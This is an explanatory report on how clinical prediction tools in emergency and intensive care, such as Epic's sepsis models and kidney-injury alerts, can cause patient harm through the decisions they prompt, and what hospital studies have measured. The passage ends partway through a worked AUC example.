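# How clinical prediction tools can detect the harm their own predictions cause in emergency and intensive care

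## What does it mean for a prediction to harm a patient?

Clinical prediction tools are computer programs that use a patient's record, scans or monitor readings to estimate how likely the patient is to have or soon develop a dangerous condition. Hospitals use them in emergency departments, on wards and in intensive care for conditions that can worsen within hours, such as sepsis (a response to infection in which the organs begin to fail), stroke and acute kidney injury. A prediction affects a patient only through what staff do in response. A doctor might give a patient fluid because the score is high, or see someone else first because no warning appeared, and either decision can harm the patient.

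### From data to outcome

Sepsis and deterioration alerts run in the background of the electronic health record. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerous falls in blood pressure from patterns that commonly precede them, such as a downward trend in pressure and a rising heart rate. Kidney-injury alerts are simpler and rely on changes in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood (*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*).

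Stroke triage software analyses brain scans for a blocked large artery. In the study *CATalyze-AI*, hospitals sent every urgent head scan to a company's cloud servers and received the prediction through Microsoft Teams. The protocol encouraged the neurologist on duty to transfer a patient if the software gave a high probability of a blockage and the neurologist also thought clot removal might help. Treatment recommenders go further and propose a dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes one research system, the AI Clinician. The system divides a sepsis patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

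The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-record company Epic Systems, is a useful example of how a prediction leads to a decision about treatment. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Suppose an elderly man comes into an emergency department with a fever. Every 15 minutes the software computes a score between 0 and 100 from his record. When his score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert on the screen. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A nurse or doctor reads the alert, examines the man, and either starts treatment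 for sepsis or dismisses the alert. Whether he recovers becomes clear hours or days later.

Any step from data to treatment can go wrong. Data may be missing. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30.1% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan for that reason. The threshold may suit another hospital's patients better than this one's. Even an accurate score may trigger a protocol that is wrong for the particular patient.

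### How often an alert is right

A few measures describe how well such a tool performs. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 patients.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| No alert | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 150, or 20%. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold, it will catch more sepsis but also get more false alerts. It might catch 40 of the 50 cases but get 280 false alerts, which would lower the positive predictive value to 12.5%.

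Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the Epic score is not an absolute probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk.

Discrimination, which researchers usually report as the AUC, measures how well a tool ranks patients by risk. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers all possible thresholds at once, it is a poor guide to what staff will experience at the threshold in use, so *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value as well. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the AUC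 was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But when the threshold at each was set to catch 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. The likely reason is that sepsis was much rarer in Cleveland (1.8% of the encounters analysed, compared with 6.4%), so for each patient with sepsis there were more patients without it who could set off false alarms.

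A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital stays around Boston while the model ran in silent mode, meaning that it ran on live data but nobody saw its output. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what nurses experience, since alerts reach them one at a time. Hospitals that tune the model to their own patients may do better. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had done so, and their AUC per prediction was between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Even there, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find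 one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

### Injury, error and near miss

An adverse event is an injury caused by a patient's care, or by a lack of care, and not by the illness alone. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety website, traces a similar definition to the Harvard Medical Practice Study. The definition covers lack of care because an omission can injure as badly as an act, and the trial design *Patient safety in elderly hip fracture patients* explicitly includes failure to diagnose or treat. A near miss is an error that could have injured a patient but didn't, sometimes because somebody caught it. In PSNet's example, a nurse hands pills to the wrong man in a shared room, and he notices and refuses them. These definitions are hard to apply. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately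 on whether a chart contains an adverse event.

A prediction-caused adverse event is one that would not have happened had the tool shown no prediction, or a different one, whatever the tool was predicting. Much of the writing on AI and adverse events is about something else. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision support and the prediction of adverse events* (Oei, Bakkes and colleagues, 2025), for example, reviews models that forecast the adverse events of ordinary care, such as drug side effects, so that doctors can prevent them. Such a model can also cause an adverse event, for instance when its warning about a drug reaction leads a doctor to withhold a drug that the patient needed.

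The definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. Y₁ is the patient's outcome after the prediction that staff saw, and Y₀ is the outcome under the comparison, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The prediction caused the death if Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1. The hospital's records contain Y₁, but nobody observes Y₀, so we can only give a probability that the prediction caused a particular patient's injury.

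Comparing total deaths can miss harm to individual patients. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without it. They make up 10% of all patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. Similarly, a hospital's death rate could stay level after it introduced a prediction tool, even if the tool saved some patients and caused others to die.

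Whether a prediction harmed a patient depends on the alternative we choose to compare it with. Richens and colleagues call this alternative the default action, and suggest a placebo for questions about a drug, or standard clinical practice for questions about a negligent decision. Suppose a patient with sepsis has a low score at eight in the evening, and the ward is so busy that staff recognise the illness only at midnight, as they would have without the tool. The low score caused no delay compared with having no tool, but a four-hour delay compared with a correct alert at eight. The definition above is broad because it includes both comparisons. Somebody who wants to know whether the hospital was safer before it installed the tool needs only the first.

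A wrong prediction is therefore not necessarily a harmful one. A nurse may glance at the patient and dismiss a false alert before it causes any injury. An accurate prediction, however, can lead to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly ranks patients with fast-growing tumours as likely to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped, and their earlier deaths then match the prediction. This is an instance of performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

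When a tool recommends treatments, it can be unclear what counts as a wrong recommendation. The simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that there is arguably no ground truth in how to resuscitate a sepsis patient. The researchers therefore wrote unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and had independent intensive-care specialists confirm them.

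### Three routes to harm on a sepsis ward

**A false alert leads to the wrong treatment.** A woman with heart failure is breathless and her heart is racing. She has no infection, but her sepsis score crosses the alert threshold, and the ward's sepsis protocol calls for intravenous fluid. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the customary minimum in septic shock has been 30 mL per kilogram of body weight. That is 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. Her heart cannot pump the extra volume, and fluid collects in her lungs. Without the alert, her doctor would have treated the heart failure.

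In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, nurse Adam Hart recalls a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The charge nurse told him to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs, so he refused, even after the charge nurse repeated the instruction. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding volume. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* records the case. Hart was recalling an event from some years earlier, and the hospital would not comment on it. His account doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis, but failing kidneys would have made the fluid risky even if the alert was right.

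The charge nurse may have insisted because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, although she was also following a protocol. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the documented risks of clinical AI. But most of the 140 studies it reviews measured short-term task performance, and few followed patients to see whether they were harmed.

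**A low score delays the right treatment.** A man on the same ward has early sepsis, but his score stays at 12 and no message appears. The nurse thinks he looks unwell, checks the score, and decides to wait for the next round of observations. He gets his antibiotics three hours later than he would have if she had trusted her own impression, and by then his kidneys are failing. If the delay caused the kidney failure, this is a prediction-caused adverse event, even though the tool sent no message.

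Missed cases are common enough for this to be a practical worry. At the threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the model missed 38% of sepsis cases. Its predecessor missed 67% in earlier research on admitted patients, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites. In one evaluation cited in *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, stroke software missed 30.8% of blockages in the smaller M2 branches of the brain's middle artery and less than 12.7% in the main trunk. A missed case injures a patient only if staff would otherwise have acted sooner, so these figures only set an upper limit on how often a miss could cause harm.

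**False alerts take staff away from other patients.** A nurse answers five sepsis alerts in one hour, all of them false. Meanwhile, a patient in another room starts bleeding after surgery, and nobody notices for 40 minutes. The model never flagged him, and its predictions about him may all have been correct, since he never had sepsis. False predictions about other patients harmed him, and his chart has no record of them.

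Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. He said staff must check every alert, which takes them away from patients the hospital already considers high-risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

Muting repeat alerts, a remedy Wong and colleagues recommend, may harm patients in another way. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC per prediction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above chance. They attribute the drop to patients who eventually develop sepsis often setting off a false alert early on, so that the mute hides the later alert that staff needed.

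### When checking takes too long

All three stories would end better if someone had time to check the advice. A decision is time-critical when the delay needed for that check can itself injure the patient (regulators give the term a separate legal meaning). *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* calls acute stroke the clearest neurological example of a workflow in which "minutes matter". Doctors give clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, and delay in removing a clot mechanically can markedly reduce the chance of a good result, according to *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*. In sepsis, prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality.

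Whether a decision is time-critical depends on how long the check takes as well as on the disease. Hart found the dialysis catheter during an ordinary examination, and looking for one delays nobody's treatment. But some hospitals can't draw and run a complete blood count within the first hour. If a doctor holds back antibiotics until the result arrives, a patient with sepsis may deteriorate in the meantime. If the doctor starts the whole protocol at once, a patient with heart failure may get two litres of fluid because of a false alert.

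## What harms and benefits have been measured in hospitals?

Most studies of prediction tools measure how accurate the tool is. A smaller number compare deaths or complications with and without the tool, and only these can show whether it helped or harmed patients. Few studies count injuries such as fluid in the lungs after a false sepsis alert. The best-known failures date from around 2020, and the tools have changed since.

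### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review.

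Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the study's researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. The study measured only accuracy, so it could not show whether any patient received late or unnecessary treatment.

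A sepsis warning is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore checked whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They assumed doctors suspected sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The model's apparent accuracy depended heavily on which predictions they counted.

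| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors began tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the AUC of their simple comparison model also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, and that model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Early in a stay, the record contains less information, which makes the task harder for any model. The study covered a single hospital, and an order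 for a blood culture is only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking.

Results were no better at two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered 145,885 visits in 2023. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Yet the same model showed a benefit in a small randomized trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland (Tarabichi et al., 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). For a randomly chosen group, doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts. Those patients got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The pharmacists' involvement may explain part of the benefit. Still, poor accuracy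 alone is not enough to infer harm, since an inaccurate alert can help if somebody responds to it well.

### The alert surge in the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that there were too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked this against data from four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They compared one week of data from three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with one week from three weeks after it.

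The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, and this alone could have raised the share. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were correct. They counted at most one alert per patient per day at a fixed threshold, so staff at a particular hospital may have seen more or fewer. Even correct alerts could have caused problems, because many sepsis protocols assume a bacterial infection and may not suit patients with a virus. It is unknown whether the surge injured anyone. Michigan's nurses noticed the increase within weeks, and the analysis was published in November 2021.

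### What changed in the second version

Epic released the second version of the model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many small decision trees and is trained on the hospital's own patients, whereas the first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. The second version's inputs still include medication given to the patient, so label leakage remains possible.

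In a 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The second version was better at every site, with an AUC per stay of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, it roughly doubled the share of alerts that were correct at most sites. It also did much better on the test that the first version had failed at Michigan. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

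These are large improvements, but a hospital can't assume that another hospital's results will apply to it. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If both hospitals set the threshold at 25, Michigan would miss more than 40% of cases, while Emory would miss fewer than 40% but get more false alerts than at 37.

Some correct warnings may also come too late to matter. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis that Epic used to train the second version of its model. The median warning came only 1.9 hours before that point at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. However,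 sepsis is easier to recognize in a prepared case summary than on a busy ward, and at both sites the warnings still tended to come before doctors placed their first orders.

The alerts were live during the validation, so they may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers note that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level, which makes a large effect less likely. They also did not design the study to measure deaths, so we don't know whether the better model saves more patients. More than 100 health-care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

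### Kidney-injury alerts and deaths in two hospitals

The strongest evidence that an alert may have killed patients comes from a randomized trial. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019. The alert used a simple rule, without machine learning. If a patient's creatinine had risen by a set amount, a message appeared whenever a doctor or other staff member who could write orders opened the patient's record. The message offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of tests. The researchers left intravenous fluids off the menu because they wanted only low-risk options. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the computer recorded the alert but did not display it.

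The ethics boards let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because they judged that the alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. The combined results from all six hospitals seemed to support this. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups. The results at the two non-teaching hospitals were very different from these overall figures.

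| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | about 1 |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 |
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 |

If patients in the alert group at the non-teaching hospitals had died at the same rate as those in usual care, about 32 would have died instead of 59.

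The researchers found the difference because they had planned to analyse each hospital separately. They added a formal test for differences between hospitals early in the trial, before the alerts began at any of the hospitals where the harm later appeared. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial but never examined the hospitals individually. It had little reason to intervene because the overall death rates were level.

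Wilson and colleagues then looked for a cause. Patients in the alert group had been somewhat more likely to have intravenous fluids ordered (38.4% compared with 34.8%), which suggested that too much fluid might be to blame. But accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did accounting for drugs, kidney consultations, the type of staff who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts they were getting. The researchers could only guess at the reason. The alert may have distracted staff from more important work or pushed them to act unnecessarily. The larger hospitals may also have had safeguards, for instance against wrong drug doses, that the smaller ones lacked.

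Differences in how ill patients were are unlikely to explain this result, because a computer assigned patients at random and the relative risk of death was still 1.58 after the researchers adjusted for such differences. The death rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low either, since two years before the trial 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had died. However, the finding rests on 92 deaths, nobody found a mechanism, and the researchers split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in many ways, and some of those divisions will show a striking difference by chance. Wilson and colleagues describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research, yet they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". Treating it as a hypothesis seems right, although a hospital with a similar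 alert would be unwise to ignore a possible near-doubling of deaths.

Later research has not settled whether alerts for acute kidney injury help or harm patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts, though fewer patients went on to worse kidney injury. Patients in the alert groups also had more dialysis, which could mean that doctors recognized the need for it sooner or that they used it unnecessarily. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that an earlier trial by Wilson's group, published in 2015, had found more dialysis among surgical patients in its alert group.

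Wilson's group also changed the alert and tested it in a new randomized trial of more than 5,000 patients who were taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury (Zoler, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, 2022). The new alert prompted doctors to reconsider those drugs, and they stopped more of them. Wilson told a conference that this had not endangered patients. Outcomes improved only in a subgroup, and this result should be treated as cautiously as a subgroup finding of harm.

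### TREWS and COMPOSER

Two other sepsis tools are the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego. Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 validation that the reported accuracy of both has generally been higher than that of the second version of Epic's tool.

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used TREWS. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert had appeared before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

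All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has obvious sepsis and a clear treatment, and respond slowly because the case is confusing or the ward is overwhelmed. Patients whose doctors respond slowly for these reasons might die more often whatever the software did. The researchers could adjust for blood pressure and laboratory results, but it is much harder to tell from the record whether a case was confusing or the ward was short-staffed.

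*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) was a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. It compared patients treated before the departments switched on COMPOSER, a tool that predicts sepsis, with patients treated afterwards. COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses, and withheld a prediction when a patient was too different from those it was trained on. The researchers estimated that deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often. The period with alerts lasted only 145 days, compared with 705 days before, so a few unusually good months could account for part of the difference.

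Both studies analysed only patients with sepsis. The woman with heart failure in the earlier example, who got fluids because of a false alert, would not be counted in either, even if she had died. Restricting a before-and-after study to sepsis patients can also exaggerate the benefit. If a new alert leads doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis will fall even though nobody's outcome has changed.

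*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that measured deaths, covering sepsis alerts of all kinds, and similarly found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. A combined estimate shares the weaknesses of the studies it includes, and most research on sepsis alerts has not been randomized.

### Randomized trials since 2024

Two large trials have since tested alerts by randomly assigning whole wards. This has an advantage over assigning individual patients, because a nurse who learns from one patient's alert may also treat the next patient differently.

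*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Groups of wards switched on their alerts one after another in random order, so the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from general changes over time. The relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening. The trial is good evidence for alerting staff to possible sepsis, but the tool was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so it doesn't show whether a machine-learning model would do better.

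*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of CONCERN, a machine-learning tool that looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them and write notes more often. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in two US health systems. On the units where staff could see the predictions, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower and patients went home sooner.

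Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% higher on those units, probably because staff recognized deteriorating patients earlier and moved them while treatment could still help. But intensive care beds are scarce, and a transfer that helps one patient may delay a bed for another. If the second patient was on a different unit, comparing units with and without the tool would not reveal the delay, and the delay might even make the tool look better.

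### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a patient on a ward will become critically ill. It uses age, vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and updates every 15 minutes. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected it to the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. When a score reaches the highest-risk threshold, the software calls the team automatically, so ward staff don't have to decide whether the patient is ill enough.

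Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the system in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. It also reports that the rapid response team attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and that transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

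After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted percentages give a reduction of about 24%, so some of the improvement probably came from the later patients being less ill to begin with. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it accounts only for differences that the hospital recorded.

A before-and-after comparison can show that deaths fell when a hospital introduced the system, but not that the system caused the fall. Over the same months, the hospital may hire more nurses, change its treatment of common infections or see the end of a bad flu season. Staff may also send more dying patients to hospice care, which lowers the number of deaths in hospital without preventing any deaths. Xi (2026) therefore describes the result as an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with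 lower mortality*.

To deal with this problem, the researchers also followed a comparison group of patients whose scores stayed just below the alert threshold. These patients are usually about as ill as those just above it, but the software doesn't call the team for them. General improvements at the hospital, such as better staffing, would help both groups. If deaths fall clearly among patients above the threshold and hardly change among those below it, such improvements become a much weaker explanation.

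The comparison group can't rule out every other explanation, because patients far above the threshold are much sicker than those just below it, and a new treatment might help only the sickest. The comparison can also hide harm. Rapid response teams are small, so while a team is busy with a patient whose score set off an automatic call, another patient just below the threshold may get worse and have to wait. If the second patient dies, the system has contributed to the death, but it would be counted in the comparison group and make the system look more effective. A rise in deaths below the threshold would therefore be a reason to investigate, and researchers should report the results for each group as well as the difference between them.

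### Treatment recommenders and the order of events

There is much less evidence from real wards about tools that recommend doses, and a recent finding casts doubt on much of the laboratory work. Many of these tools use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a long series of past decisions which actions tend to lead to good outcomes. In 2026 Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported in npj Digital Medicine that many such studies of sepsis treatment had put events in the wrong order. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers the team examined contained the mistake, including one of his own earlier papers.

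The mistake comes from dividing time into blocks and pairing a summary of the patient's condition over each block with the treatment given in the same block. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at noon, a doctor starts noradrenaline at one, and the pressure has recovered by four. A summary of the block from noon to four includes the recovery, but the researchers treat it as if the doctor had seen it before choosing the drug. The program then learns that doctors give noradrenaline to patients whose blood pressure is fairly good, although the drug caused the improvement. Researchers can correct this by pairing each summary with the treatment in the following block.

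Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because researchers usually prepare the test data in the same way, which makes the program's results look better than they should. Tang and colleagues estimated that a program with this flaw would recommend too much or too little treatment for nearly half of the patient conditions it distinguishes. In their simulations, a program trained on the misaligned data made no difference to deaths, while one trained on corrected data reduced them by 8 to 10%.

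The study used real hospital records, but it simulated the deaths, the lives saved and the benefit of the correction. Nobody in it treated a patient on the programs' advice. The finding is good evidence that many published results are unreliable, but not that a dosing tool has injured patients or that a corrected one would save them.

### How many studies looked for harm?

Eight of the hospital studies described here measured patient outcomes: the Cleveland trial of Epic's first model, the two kidney-alert trials from Wilson's group, the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, the two ward trials, and the evaluation of the Deterioration Index. All eight were designed to find a benefit. Another five, including both validations of Epic's models and the study of the COVID-19 surge, measured accuracy or the number of alerts. These five were designed to find weaknesses in the tool, not to check whether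 those weaknesses had injured anyone. None of the 13 studies used injuries caused by the tool as its main outcome.

The 2021 kidney trial came closest. Its rules for recommending an early stop required weaker statistical evidence of harm than of benefit, and its researchers investigated the deaths after finding them. But they had chosen the number of patients to detect a 20% relative reduction in bad outcomes. Across all six hospitals, the result was compatible with anything from a 1.7 percentage point fall in the death rate to a 1.1 point rise. An alert that killed one in every 200 patients would raise the death rate by half a point, well within that range.

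*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found 36 studies of sepsis alerts from 2010 to 2021. Six were randomized, and four used machine learning. For kidney alerts, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten non-randomized studies and three randomized trials before its own. Seven of the non-randomized studies reported better patient outcomes. The randomized trials found less benefit, and the signs of harm came from them.

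## Why can a model stay accurate while it harms patients?

Trials like the one that revealed the kidney-alert deaths are slow and expensive. Common advice, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is to keep measuring a model's accuracy after the hospital has switched it on. The hospital keeps the tool if the AUC holds up, and retrains it or turns it off if the AUC drops. This check can mislead because staff who act on a prediction may change the outcome the hospital later uses to judge it. The model's measured accuracy can therefore rise because patients died or fall because they lived.

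### How a prediction changes its own outcome

A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast that the oil price will rise by $20 next week may lead people to buy oil now, which pushes the price up. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) take this comparison from a popular history book and argue that predictions in intensive care mostly behave like the oil forecast.

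This effect is called performativity, a term from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it. In a hospital, a model learns from old records how often patients with certain readings died. It gives a new patient a score, and a doctor who sees the score changes the treatment. The treatment changes the patient's chance of survival, and the outcome goes into the record. When the hospital checks the model a year later, it compares the score with an outcome that the score influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the notation D(θ) for the data that appear after deployment, where θ stands for the settings of the model in use, since a different model would have produced different data.

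Acting on a prediction can make it less likely or more likely to come true, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each. A high predicted risk of readmission may prompt extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction turns out wrong. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

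### One model at two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to predict which ward patients will die. Each hospital has 200 patients, and the model flags 100 of them as high-risk. At each hospital, 40 flagged patients and 20 unflagged patients die before staff see any flags. These numbers are invented.

To find the AUC, we pair every patient who died with every patient who survived. A pair scores 1 if only the patient who died had a flag, ½ if both or neither had one, and 0 if only the survivor had one. With 60 deaths and 140 survivors, there are 8,400 pairs. In 40 × 80 = 3,200 of them, only the patient who died had a flag. In another 40 × 60 + 20 × 80 = 4,000, both or neither had one. The AUC is (3,200 + ½ × 4,000) / 8,400, or 0.62.

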